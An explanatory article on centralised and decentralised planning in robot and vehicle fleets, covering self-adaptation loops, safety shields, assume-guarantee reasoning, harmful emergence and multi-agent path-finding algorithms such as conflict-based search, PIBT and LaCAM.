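# Centralised and decentralised adaptation in multi-robot and multi-vehicle systems

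## What is the difference between one planner and many?

A multi-robot system is a group of robots or automated vehicles that share a space, a task or both, such as shelf-carrying robots in a warehouse, driverless taxis in a city or drones over a disaster area. Each robot needs a decision about where to go next many times a minute, and a new one when a box falls across its path or its battery runs low. In a centralised system, a single planner (a program, or sometimes a person, that turns observations into actions) receives the observations and chooses for every robot. In a decentralised system, every robot has its own planner, which chooses from its own observations and any messages it receives. Many real fleets mix the two, with a central office making some of the decisions and the vehicles making the rest on board. The choice affects many robots. Amazon alone had deployed its millionth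 by mid-2025 (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

### From one robot to a fleet

In the classic account, a single robot runs a sense-plan-act cycle. A sensing system turns raw sonar or camera readings into a model of the surroundings, a planner uses that model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carries the plan out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes this cycle and two ways it fails. Planning takes time, so the world may have changed before the plan is ready. A step may also turn out differently from what the planner expected, leaving the robot to carry out the remaining steps in a situation they no longer suit. For example, a robot that takes one wrong turn may keep following its plan until a researcher has to chase it to press the emergency stop.

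Around 1990, several groups arrived at much the same remedy of running processes side by side at different speeds. A fast controller connects sensors directly to motors and keeps the robot from hitting walls. A slow planner does the long searches, and a sequencer between the two chooses which fast behaviour runs at any moment.

With a fleet, the thing to decide becomes larger. Suppose there are n robots, and robot i observes oᵢ and takes action aᵢ. The combination of all their actions at one moment, (a₁, …, aₙ), is the joint action. A central planner is one function of everything that anyone has observed:

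(a₁, …, aₙ) = F(o₁, …, oₙ)

Separate planners are n functions, one for each robot, where mᵢ stands for the messages that robot i has received:

aᵢ = fᵢ(oᵢ, mᵢ)

Whether two robots collide depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all the robots' actions. A single planner F outputs the joint action directly. When there are many planners, none of them outputs it, and it arises only when all the robots move.

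In *Decentralized, Self-organizing, Potential field-based Control for Individually-motivated, Mobile Agents*, Masoud (2016) describes a central planner with a two-way link to each robot. It observes all the robots and their surroundings, searches their combined actions for a sequence without conflicts, and sends each robot instructions to execute without further planning. Masoud adds that any such solution is short-lived, because conditions change while the planner is calculating and sending the instructions. This is Gat's first difficulty again, with the number of robots and the delay of the radio link added to it.

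### Adaptation, and the loop that produces it

Adaptation means changing a plan, behaviour or configuration during operation in response to what the system has sensed. A small robot in *A MAPE-K-Based Method for Architectural Conformance Checking in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2024), which follows a wall at a set distance, illustrates how this differs from ordinary control. An inner loop measures the distance and corrects the wheels, which makes the robot zigzag. An outer loop monitors the inner one and adjusts the strength of its corrections to narrow the zigzag. The inner loop alone would be ordinary control because it applies a fixed rule, and the outer loop adds adaptation by changing that rule. The distinction is partly a matter of convention (the study describes both loops in the same vocabulary), but a robot that works out a new route around an obstacle is clearly adapting.

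That vocabulary comes from computer administration. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed that large computer systems should manage themselves. Each component would have a manager that monitors, analyses, plans and executes, with all four steps drawing on a store of knowledge. Engineers now call this MAPE-K. Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues (2025) apply the same steps to robots in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*. A warehouse robot facing a closed aisle, for example, would monitor by collecting readings from its laser scanner and wheels. Its software would then analyse the readings by comparing them with the map, and classify the blockage as a permanent closure rather than a passing queue. It would plan a detour and execute it. The knowledge is the map and the record of earlier blockages and how detours turned out. Sartaj and colleagues also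 describe MAPLE-K, which adds a "legitimate" step between planning and execution to check whether the proposed change is safe.

In the textbook form, the manager is separate software, so that engineers can develop and verify it apart from the system it manages. The separation adds delay. The ground vehicle in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) has only a cheap processor, so its designers run the whole loop inside the control cycle, giving up modularity to keep the delay short.

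### Three questions inside the word "centralised"

When several robots adapt, each step of the loop can happen in a different place. A fleet can combine its observations in one place, make the decision in another, and have a different person or machine carry out the action, as four familiar systems show.

| System | Observations | Decisions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fleet with one server | Robots report position and status to the server | The server assigns tasks and routes | Each robot drives its route and brakes for obstacles |
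| Robotaxis with a shared dispatcher | Each car's sensors feed its own planner; the dispatcher gets location and availability | The dispatcher picks a car for each passenger; the car decides how to drive | Each car steers and brakes itself |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Radar and position reports reach the controller; crews have their own instruments | The controller sets headings, heights and landing order; the crew decides how to fly them | Crew and autopilot |
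| Swarm without a leader | Each robot senses its neighbours | Each robot decides for itself | Each robot moves itself |

The last column hardly varies, since wheels and wings are always on the vehicle. Systems can differ, though, in how much the vehicle may decide for itself while carrying out an order. A warehouse robot may be allowed only to stop, whereas an aircraft's crew can refuse an instruction that would endanger the flight.

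The warehouse row comes closest to pure central planning. *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025), a review of industrial fleets, describes a central agent that communicates continuously with all the robots, calculates what each task would cost each robot and assigns the work accordingly. Real warehouses can be harder to classify. An Amazon vice president, quoted by Digital Commerce 360, compared DeepFleet, the company's AI model for its robots, to a city's traffic management system. But a city's traffic system leaves the steering to the drivers. The research paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), presents a set of models that learn how robot fleets move, intended as a basis for forecasting congestion, adapting routes and rescheduling work. One central server or many on-board planners could use a congestion forecast equally well.

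Air traffic control is only partly centralised, because each controller handles one sector and hands aircraft on to the next. Robotaxis have a central planner only for assigning rides. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that taxi companies and firms such as Uber and Lyft already assign rides by centralised policies. Matching cars to passengers does not settle which car goes first at a narrow gap. This matters because some robotaxi fleets have blocked streets.

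Swarms can switch between decentralised and centralised control while they work. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) cites leaderless swarms of a thousand robots that have self-assembled, and an architecture in which robots elect a temporary "brain" robot to supervise sensing and decisions for part of the swarm. The paper's own subject is the opposite switch, from central planning to self-organisation when conditions force it.

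Writers disagree about how many of the three answers must be "on board" for a system to count as decentralised. Masoud requires all three, so each agent must gather data, process it and act independently, without exchanging messages. Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, consider only where decisions are made, regardless of how the robots get their information. Their usage is more practical for fleets, since two cars that radio their positions to each other still choose their actions separately. Control engineers often call a system "decentralised" when its agents exchange no messages and "distributed" when they do.

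*On Patterns for Decentralized Control in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues, 2012) separates "distribution", meaning which machines hold the software, from "decentralisation", meaning how components coordinate their control decisions. Ten separate planners could run on one server, and one planner could run across a whole data centre. The paper also treats each of the four steps of the loop as one that designers can centralise or not, and catalogues patterns for connecting the resulting loops. Partly decentralised designs are common in practice. *Decentralized Self-Adaptive Systems* (Quin, Weyns and Gheibi, 2021) reviewed 96 studies of self-adapting software of all kinds and found 102 applications with at least one decentralised step. Designers had decentralised monitoring and execution but kept analysis and planning central in 20 of these applications, and had decentralised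 all four steps in only 15.

### Whose goals the planners serve

The number of planners in a system is independent of whether they share a goal. One company's robotaxis each plan their own driving, yet all of them serve the company. If a rival company's cars join them on the street, there are more planners, and the two fleets share little more than the goal of avoiding collisions. Mariani and colleagues make this distinction for parking, where private cars compete for scarce spaces, while cars from one fleet have reason to divide the spaces sensibly. A single central controller also commonly serves parties with different goals. A traffic light directs drivers who each have their own destination, and an air traffic controller sequences the aircraft of competing airlines.

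A shared goal is not enough to coordinate robots. Karam and colleagues imagine warehouse robots that share the goal of clearing the floor, where each heads for a random package or whichever looks best. Two of them may go for the same package. Their decisions become coupled once each robot broadcasts which package it intends to fetch and the others take that into account. Karam and colleagues insist that a robot that receives a message but decides as it would have anyway is not coordinating.

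People also mistake identical software for central control. Developers may write or train the program centrally. In one common method, centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning process uses information about the whole group, and each robot then runs the resulting policy alone. On the road, however, two cars with the same program f and observations o₁ and o₂ compute f(o₁) and f(o₂) separately, each without the other's result. If the cars are in mirror-image positions, so that their observations match, a program with no random element gives them the same action. A central planner could send one car forward and hold the other, but two copies of f need something to break the tie, such as a serial number, a coin toss or a message.

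### What each side claims, and how to test it

The usual argument for one planner is that it has information about the whole system, so it can find the best joint action and give guarantees about it. Many planners are usually preferred because they scale to large groups, react faster and survive the loss of a member. *Autonomy Loops for Monitoring, Operational Data Analytics, Feedback, and Response* (2024), which is about running supercomputers, describes the standard trade-off, in which central planning can meet global objectives but scales poorly, while separate loops scale well but may become unstable through side effects on one another. *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* adds that robots without data from distant colleagues mostly reach only locally optimal solutions. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) credits decentralised approaches with making systems scalable,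 resilient and flexible. Masoud holds that a central controller for a large traffic system could not adapt in time, because its worst-case workload grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Researchers have tested these claims less than their familiarity suggests. Quin and colleagues found that 38 of their 96 studies gave scalability as a motive for decentralising and 14 gave reliability, but only 14 reported any trade-off. So designers tend to offer these properties as reasons for a choice they have already made.

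In at least one experiment, a centralised design tolerated a failure better than distributed control did, contrary to the usual expectation. *Learning to crawl* (2025) compares ways of controlling a crawler that moves by means of many suckers. When the sucker at the head failed, performance fell by 60% under fully distributed control and by less than 20% under the most robust centralised design. The paper attributes this to each sucker under central control responding to the state of the whole body, and so depending less on any one neighbour. The crawler is a single body and only its limbs failed, so the result does not answer the familiar objection that the central planner itself can fail. Claims that a system survives failures therefore need to specify which part has failed.

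Mariani and colleagues take two criteria for such a test from the theory of concurrent computing. Safety means that something bad never happens, in this case that two cars never occupy the same piece of road at the same time. Progress, which computer scientists call liveness, means that something good eventually happens, in this case that every car eventually crosses the junction. Engineers often accept a very small probability of the bad event and set a deadline for the good one. Average delay and similar figures then measure how well a system performs beyond these requirements.

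A fleet can avoid every collision and still make no progress. Suppose four cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each side, and the rule is to give way to the right. Each has a car on its right, so each waits. This is a deadlock, in which each vehicle waits for another and none will ever move. In a livelock, the vehicles keep moving but still get nowhere, as when two robots meet in a corridor, both sidestep to the same side, both step back, and repeat. Progress can also fail for a single vehicle if the others keep going ahead of it, which is called starvation. A deadlock is harder to detect than a collision because, from inside one of the four cars, it looks the same as a slow queue. Telling them apart requires a view of the whole ring of waiting cars.

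## How can robots that are each safe be unsafe together?

Two robots and one free cell are enough to cause a collision or a deadlock. Suppose robots A and B face each other in a warehouse aisle mapped as square cells, with one free cell between them. A side aisle opens off that cell, and both robots' routes turn into it. At the next step each robot can wait or advance, so there are four joint actions.

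| | B waits | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | Safe, but nobody moves | Safe, and B turns off |
| A advances | Safe, and A turns off | Collision |

Robot A can safely advance if robot B waits, and B can safely advance if A waits. A central planner can choose any of the three safe joint actions, in which at least one robot waits. If the robots have separate planners that decide at the same moment without exchanging messages, each planner chooses only its own robot's action, so the robots may both advance, which is unsafe.

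*Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) calls a state s individually safe if a score r(s), which depends only on one robot's state, reaches a threshold h. It separately defines a set U of jointly unsafe combinations of states. In one of its examples, a group of rovers is on Mars. Steep ground is individually unsafe, and two rovers in the same region are jointly unsafe because they may collide. Every rover can satisfy r(s) ≥ h while the group is in U, because r does not depend on the other rovers' states.

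Zhu and colleagues had each robot learn to predict the others' actions from their past ones and avoid moves whose estimated risk of ending in U was too high. If every move was too risky, the robot took the least risky one. This makes ending in U less likely but doesn't rule it out. Much of the later work has sought guarantees by using a shield, a filter that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before a robot carries them out. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) describes a central shield that checks the robots' proposed joint action and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one, changing as few robots' actions as possible. Without a central computer, each robot needs its own shield, and the actions the shields allow must be safe in combination.

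### What each planner may permit

Let Pᵢ be the set of actions that robot i's planner permits at some moment, and let S be the set of safe joint actions. Planners that choose without communicating may produce any combination of permitted actions, so the group is safe only if every such combination is in S:

P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ ⊆ S

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) calls a shield with this property Cartesian, after the Cartesian product on the left. In the aisle, if both robots' sets contain "advance", the product contains the joint action that causes the collision. One robot must therefore give up advancing, although three of the four joint actions are safe.

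A planner working alone has two obvious ways to choose which actions to permit, and both cause problems. It can permit an action if at least one action by the other robot would make it safe. Both robots then permit advancing, and they may collide. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, warn against this using the same pattern of three safe combinations and one unsafe one. Alternatively, the planner can permit an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does. Both robots then permit only waiting, and neither moves. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from this second problem.

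There are two better arrangements. Either A may advance and B must wait, or B may advance and A must wait. Nothing about the aisle favours either one, so the planners choose using a coordination rule, which is a convention they both know. It can be a priority, a serial number or a shared duty to give way. The rules that moving robots use to avoid collisions are of the same kind.

Melcer and colleagues' algorithm makes the choice mechanically while it splits a central shield into one shield per robot. In the aisle, it could start from one safe joint action, such as both robots waiting, and then check whether to let A advance as well. The only new combination is A advancing while B waits, which is safe, so A gets permission. Letting B advance too would add two combinations, one of which is the collision, so B does not get permission. A gets right of way only because the algorithm checked A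 first.

In their tests, giving up these permissions made little difference on average. Two simulated robots had to swap places on four small maps. Each robot had five possible actions, making 25 joint actions, of which the central shield permitted 23.30 on average and the separate shields 22.07. No collisions occurred in testing under either arrangement. Without a shield, the robots averaged 12.3 violations per 100 test runs on the worst map, but none on two maps with fixed starting positions. The robots' scores were mostly similar under both kinds of shield, though on one map with random starts they averaged 80.3 with separate shields and 88.4 with the central one. The separate shields' extra restrictions apply only when the robots are close to each other, which in a crowded aisle is most of the time.

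Other requirements leave robots much less freedom to choose their own actions. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a rule that an even number of robots must choose a certain action. If any robot is free to choose whether to take that action, its choice can make the number odd, so someone must fix every robot's action in advance.

Their shields also assume that every robot can work out the same description of the situation, such as the robots' relative positions. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), by the same three researchers, addresses the case in which robots observe different things. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compiles a written description of safe group behaviour into separate shields that need neither messages nor a shared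 state, and reports a case study without collisions. In all this work the robots act separately, but their permissions were designed together. The guarantee covers only the model the designers wrote down, and Melcer and colleagues report that several of their early models contained "subtle but serious bugs".

A coordination rule works only if all the planners share it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested mismatched rules in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by fine-tuning two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, to choose driving actions. One copy learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Unmodified copies failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, whereas the fine-tuned pair failed in 31 of 40, leaving no clear path for the emergency vehicle. A high failure rate was expected because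 the models were trained to disagree. But each copy had learned a rule that works among drivers who share it, so testing it only with copies trained on the same rule would have revealed little wrong. Robots from two suppliers could likewise pass separate tests and still be unsafe together.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Right of way can also be put as a promise. B promises to wait, and A relies on the promise when it advances. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, a method that *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. The usual notation is

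⟨assumption⟩ component ⟨guarantee⟩

and in the aisle it gives ⟨B waits⟩ A ⟨no collision⟩. That statement is true even if A advances. It is of no use, however, until something else establishes that B does wait.

Brorholt and colleagues apply the method to a line of cars with automatic cruise control. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, and once a second it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The gap must stay above zero and below 200 metres. The natural way to divide the task is to make each car responsible for the gap ahead of it. No shield can guarantee that gap for a car that has another behind it, because the car behind might hit it and leave it standing damaged on the road, unable to control the gap.

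The researchers solved this by letting each car assume that the car behind will not hit it, as human drivers do. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its guarantee needs no assumption. The second car from the back relies on that guarantee, the third relies on the second's, and so on. The separate shields were also far easier to compute. The team gave up on computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they cut the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took three seconds.

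The proof works because the promises have an order, starting with a car that relies on nobody. Without an order, promises can depend on each other and guarantee nothing. Suppose A promises, "I will wait at this step if B waits at this step", and B promises the same about A. Both keep their word if they both wait, but also if they both advance, because then neither condition is met. Circular promises like these therefore don't rule out the collision. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing each car to rely only on cars earlier in the order.

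Mutual dependence can nevertheless be sound if each promise relies only on what the others did up to the previous moment. Put the cars on a ring road, so that there is no rearmost car, and write Gᵢ(t) for the statement that car i has kept a safe gap up to time t. Suppose that the gaps are safe at the start, so that G₁(0), …, Gₙ(0) all hold, and that every car i satisfies

if G₁(t), …, Gₙ(t) all hold, then Gᵢ(t+1) holds.

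If no cars have collided so far, none is damaged, so each can keep its gap for one more second. The next second is therefore safe for all of them, and the same reasoning applies to every second after it. The argument uses safety up to time t to establish safety at t+1, and it would be circular if its conclusion were about t instead. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which is about computer networks, credits Misra and Chandy with using this kind of induction over time in 1981 to justify circular rules.

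Adalat and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure that checks a set of promises together. A program starts with a list of every state the system could be in. It deletes any state where a promise is broken, and any state where the robots can't each be given a set of permitted actions such that every combination leads to a state still on the list. It repeats this until no more states can be deleted. The promises pass if together they imply the overall safety requirement and the starting state is still on the list. The robots then don't need to exchange messages, because any combination of permitted actions leads to another state on the list.

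In the aisle, A regains its permission to advance if B promises to wait. In one of the team's six simulated tasks, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to its goal. Without promises, the runner must stay out of the doorways because the others could walk off at any moment. It can go through once they promise to stay on their plates until it arrives. On three of the tasks, including a simulated warehouse, the researchers found that the chosen safety requirement could not be split into separate shields without promises. Where ordinary separate shields were possible, adding promises raised the robots' scores and brought them closer to those of a jointly controlled team.

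The proof holds only while everyone keeps to the same promises, so Adalat and colleagues change the set of promises only between runs. This is a problem for robots that adapt during a run. A robot may sensibly decide, from its own observations, to leave its plate for a more useful task, even though the runner's safety depends on it staying there.

### When local goals do not add up to the global one

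So far the designers knew the joint requirement exactly. In practice they often give each robot a goal of its own and expect the fleet's behaviour to follow. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse how this goes wrong. They write πᵢ for the policy of robot i, π for the joint behaviour of all the robots, and F for a specification that is either met or not. A property is emergent if

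F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

where ∧ means "and". Checking the robots one at a time then gives a different answer from checking them together. The formula also covers pleasant surprises, in which a group manages what its members could not.

Altmann and colleagues distinguish the specification the designer has in mind, F*, from the local specifications the designer writes for the robots, F̂₁, …, F̂ₙ. Harmful emergence occurs when every robot meets its local specification but the system still violates F*. They trace the gap to two approximations. First, the designer splits a global goal into local ones and loses whatever concerned the interaction between robots. Then somebody programs or trains a policy for each local goal, and the policy may meet it only most of the time. The first loss remains even if every policy always meets its local goal.

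They demonstrate this with two simulated robots on a grid. In both tasks, each robot loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target, so the shortest route scores highest. Some robots plan their route with a simple search, and others learn by trial and error. Each prepares alone, without information about the other, as products from different vendors might.

In the first task, the robots must collect coins laid out along a quarter circle. One robot starts equally far from the coins at the two ends, so it may set off towards the end where the other robot is already closer. The other robot takes that coin and moves on to the next. The first robot keeps heading for the nearest remaining coin, so it follows the other along the whole arc without collecting anything. In one example with five coins, this took 20 steps. The researchers then generated 20 random layouts, and both types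 of robot showed this chasing behaviour in 15 of them.

In the second task, which is similar to the aisle example, two robots start in separate rooms joined by a door. Each robot's target is in the other room, and both robots are equally far from the door, so they arrive together and neither can pass. The simulation stopped after 30 steps with both targets unreached. Each robot was following the shortest route available to a robot on its own, so neither had made a mistake by the standard it was given.

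Altmann and colleagues propose changing the robots' local goals or observations rather than adding a central planner. In the coin task, they made the cost of a step depend on its height in the grid, which sent the undecided planning robot upwards. They gave the learning robots a new distance measure that made a coin seem further away if the other robot stood in the path. The robots then shared the work. In the example layout, one collected two coins and the other three, and across the random layouts the average saving was at least four steps.

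Warping the step costs kept the planning robots from arriving at the door together, and both reached their targets in 16.8 steps on average. One learning robot received an extra target that sent it on a two-step detour first, and the learning pair needed 13 steps on average. Training succeeded in only six of ten attempts.

These changes amount to coordination rules hidden in the cost of a step or the choice of a target. They break the tie between two robots in the same situation, as a serial number would. But the cost formulas suit particular rooms and starting positions, and might make the robots arrive together again if they started elsewhere. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that the distance measure can fail when two paths cross just before a coin. A plain rule that one robot goes first at doors would be easier to reuse in a new building, if both vendors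 adopted it.

### The kinds of unwanted outcome

A collision is only the most visible way for individually sensible behaviour to go wrong. Five outcomes matter for fleets of robots and vehicles.

| Outcome | How separate choices produce it | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Two robots enter the same cell, each expecting the other to wait | Safety |
| Standstill | Each robot waits for another to move first | Progress |
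| Amplified disturbance | Each car in a line brakes a little harder than the one ahead, until the cars at the back stop | Performance, and safety if the gaps run out |
| Slower traffic for all | Every car takes the route that is quickest for itself, and the shared road fills up | Performance |
| Blocked third parties | Vehicles make a cautious stop where an ambulance or a bus needs to pass | The progress of people outside the fleet |

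Hammond and colleagues classify failures between AI systems by the systems' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to act together despite a shared goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between systems with different goals, and includes ordinary waste as well as fights. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as price fixing, and has little relevance here.

Collisions and standstills within one company's fleet are clearly miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues also apply the term to cars with different owners on the same road, because each would lose far more in a crash than it could gain by pushing ahead. Slower traffic for all fits better under conflict, because each driver or passenger wants to arrive early and the best route for one may delay the others. A rule about who goes first does not remove that difference in interests.

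Cars can amplify a disturbance whether or not they share a goal. This can happen even when they are all designed to give a smooth journey and all use the same controller. Hammond and colleagues list the mechanism as a separate risk factor, "destabilising dynamics", in which systems that adapt to one another set up feedback loops.

They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except where decisions take a split second or messages take too many resources to send. Robots at a shared door often have time to exchange messages, but cars approaching each other at speed may not, so they need a rule they already share.

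Failures that block a third party are harder to classify. In the experiment with the emergency vehicles, Hammond and colleagues could call the failure miscoordination because both models were supposed to clear the way. A fleet whose planners have no such instruction can coordinate perfectly, avoid every collision, and still hold up an ambulance. Better communication between its vehicles would not help, because none of them is instructed to make way. In Altmann's terms, the designer left the ambulance out of every local specification, and a central planner using the same specifications would not account for it either.

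## How does one planner coordinate a fleet, and what limits it?

A planner that knows every robot's position can prevent a collision by choosing a safe joint action. To run a fleet, it has to do this at every step while also moving each robot towards its goal. Researchers call this problem multi-agent path finding.

### The problem and its size

The map is a graph, meaning a set of cells with links between neighbours. Each robot has a start and a goal. Time advances in equal steps, and at each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Write xᵢ(t) for the cell that robot i occupies at time t. The common version of the problem, which *EECBS* (2020) uses, forbids two kinds of conflict between robots i and j:

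vertex conflict: xᵢ(t) = xⱼ(t)

swap conflict: xᵢ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) and xⱼ(t+1) = xᵢ(t)

In a vertex conflict, two robots are in the same cell at the same time. In a swap conflict, they exchange cells and would have to pass through each other. Some stricter versions also forbid following conflicts, which *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) defines as a robot entering a cell that another robot occupied one step earlier. This restriction also rules out swaps, and the resulting plans suit robots that need a gap between them.

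A plan's cost depends on the arrival times T₁, …, Tₙ. There are two usual measures:

sum of costs = T₁ + … + Tₙ

makespan = max(T₁, …, Tₙ)

The sum of costs is the total time the robots take to reach their goals, and the makespan is the time at which the last one arrives. *A Summary of Adaptation of Techniques from Search-based Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) gives an example in which no plan minimises both, so an operator may have to choose between them. Warehouse robots get a new goal each time they reach one, so research on warehouses usually measures throughput, the number of goals reached per step.

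Planning for a whole fleet is difficult because the robots' positions and moves can be combined in so many ways. Ten robots on 100 cells have 100 × 99 × … × 91 possible placements, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁹. If each robot can wait or move in four directions, the fleet has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint moves at each step. An eleventh robot would multiply the placements by 90 and the joint moves by five. Many of these moves end in collisions, but a planner that searched them one by one would still have to check each of them.

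### Searching only where paths collide

Most robots in a large building never get in each other's way, so a planner can start by routing each one as if it were alone. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015) built on this in *Conflict-Based Search for Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding*. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Find a shortest path for each robot, ignoring the others.
2. Look for a conflict between the paths. If there is none, the plan is finished.
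3. Otherwise, make two copies of the plan. In one, forbid the first robot from making the conflicting move, and in the other, forbid the second robot.
4. In each copy, find a new path for the robot with the new constraint. Then take the cheapest plan not yet examined and return to step 2.

Suppose a corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a passing bay beside cell 2. Robot A wants to go from cell 1 to cell 4, and robot B from 4 to 1. The search begins like this:

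| Plan | New constraint | A's path | B's path | Sum of costs | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6 | They swap cells 2 and 3 at step 2 |
| 2, from plan 1 | A may not move from 2 to 3 at step 2 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7 | Both are in cell 2 at step 2 |
| 3, from plan 1 | B may not move from 3 to 2 at step 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7 | Both are in cell 3 at step 2 |
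| 4, from plan 2 | A may also not be in cell 2 at step 2 | 1, 2, bay, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8 | None |

In plan 4, A pulls into the bay while B passes. A could have taken other paths of the same length, such as waiting in cell 1 for two steps, but they lead to another conflict, so the example assumes that the program breaks ties in favour of paths with fewer conflicts. The search can't stop at plan 4 until it has also split plan 3, which is shorter. Splitting plans 2 and 3 also produces three other plans, which all have a length of 8 and still contain a conflict. No shorter plan remains, so plan 4 is optimal.

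Splitting a plan never discards a collision-free solution, because at least one of the two robots avoids the conflicting move in any such solution, so at least one copy still allows it. Adding constraints also can't make a path shorter, so the first conflict-free plan the search selects is as short as any other.

The algorithm examined seven plans to get two robots past each other. Each further conflict may double that number, and in open space many conflicts are versions of the same one. For example, two robots crossing an empty rectangle have many equally short paths that collide in different cells, and the search may have to rule out each collision separately. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) groups such conflicts so that a planner can resolve them together. *EECBS* accepts any plan within a chosen factor of optimal. Optimal solvers such as conflict-based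 search still do not scale to hundreds of robots, according to *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026).

### Planning in order of priority

Prioritised planning takes much less computation. The planner puts the robots in order and finds a path for each in turn that avoids the robots already planned. It plans each robot once, but it never revises an earlier path to help a later robot.

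In the four-cell corridor, this works only if B goes first. B then drives straight through and A uses the bay. If A goes first, it reaches cell 3 before B can get to the bay, and B has no path.

If we add a cell 0 at A's end, as A's start and B's goal, the bay is exactly halfway and no planning order works. Whichever robot plans first takes the direct route and reaches cell 2 at step 2. The other can't reach the bay until step 3, so it has no path. The two could still pass if B waited one step while A entered the bay, taking 11 steps between them, but prioritised planning never makes the first robot wait or detour for the second.

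*Scalable Long-Horizon Planning with Staggered Updates for Lifelong MAPF* (Sanjay and Li, 2026) describes the same weakness in Token Passing, an early planner for warehouses. Token Passing plans a robot's path only when the robot gets a new goal, and treats all existing paths as fixed. If one of those paths obstructs a bottleneck, the robot with the new goal may be stuck permanently. The method guarantees a solution only on maps where a robot can travel between any two goals without crossing a third. A warehouse can meet that condition if its designers keep parking places and workstations off the through routes.

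### Pushing robots out of the way

Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT) plans only the next step. In Sanjay and Li's description, the planner ranks all the robots, often by how long each has been travelling to its goal. The highest-ranked robot picks its best next cell. If that cell is occupied, the robot there must immediately choose its own next cell, and it temporarily inherits the higher rank so that it can push others in turn. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, the planner backtracks and makes the previous robot try its next-best cell.

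This is fast because the planner considers joint moves only where robots touch. But a robot that looks one step ahead can push another into a dead end. Suppose A has the higher rank in the five-cell corridor. A and B move towards each other until A is in cell 2 and B is in cell 3. A then pushes B back to cell 4, which is A's own goal. B has nowhere left to go and nothing makes A retreat, so they stay there permanently, even though the bay behind them is empty. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) reports that PIBT on its own often ends in deadlock or livelock.

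Whether this happens depends partly on the building. Sanjay and Li prove that every robot reaches its goal under their extension of PIBT if the planner ranks robots by travelling time, the robots do not stop to work at their goals, and the graph is biconnected. A graph is biconnected if removing any single cell leaves the rest connected. A loop of aisles meets this condition, but the corridor with a bay does not.

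LaCAM (lazy constraints addition search) adds a way to recover from PIBT's mistakes. *LaCAM* (2022) introduced it as a search over placements, each recording every robot's position. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (2024) notes that a placement of N robots can have up to 5ᴺ − 1 successors, which is too many to list. LaCAM therefore uses PIBT to generate just one and continues from there. If the search returns to a placement it has already seen, it adds a constraint, such as "A must move back to cell 2", and uses PIBT to generate another successor. In the corridor, this would eventually force one robot into the bay.

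LaCAM can work through every reachable placement in this way, so given enough time it finds a solution whenever one exists. Its successor LaCAM* keeps searching after the first solution and improves it, according to *Engineering LaCAM* (2023). *A Lightweight Traffic Map for Efficient Anytime LaCAM* (2026) mentions another addition, a rule for swapping two robots' places that breaks local livelocks and shortens the search in crowded areas.

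### How large a fleet can one planner handle?

In simulation, one planner can now choose moves for 10,000 robots in under a hundredth of a second. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) compares several planners on the same six maps, with 10,000 robots on each. The table gives the results for a warehouse map and a street map of Berlin.

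| Planner | Warehouse: goals per step | Warehouse: time per step | Berlin: goals per step | Berlin: time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBT | 19.07 | 7.4 ms | 14.92 | 7.0 ms |
| TrafficFlow, which adds routes around congestion to PIBT | 27.45 | 199 ms | 27.12 | 229 ms |
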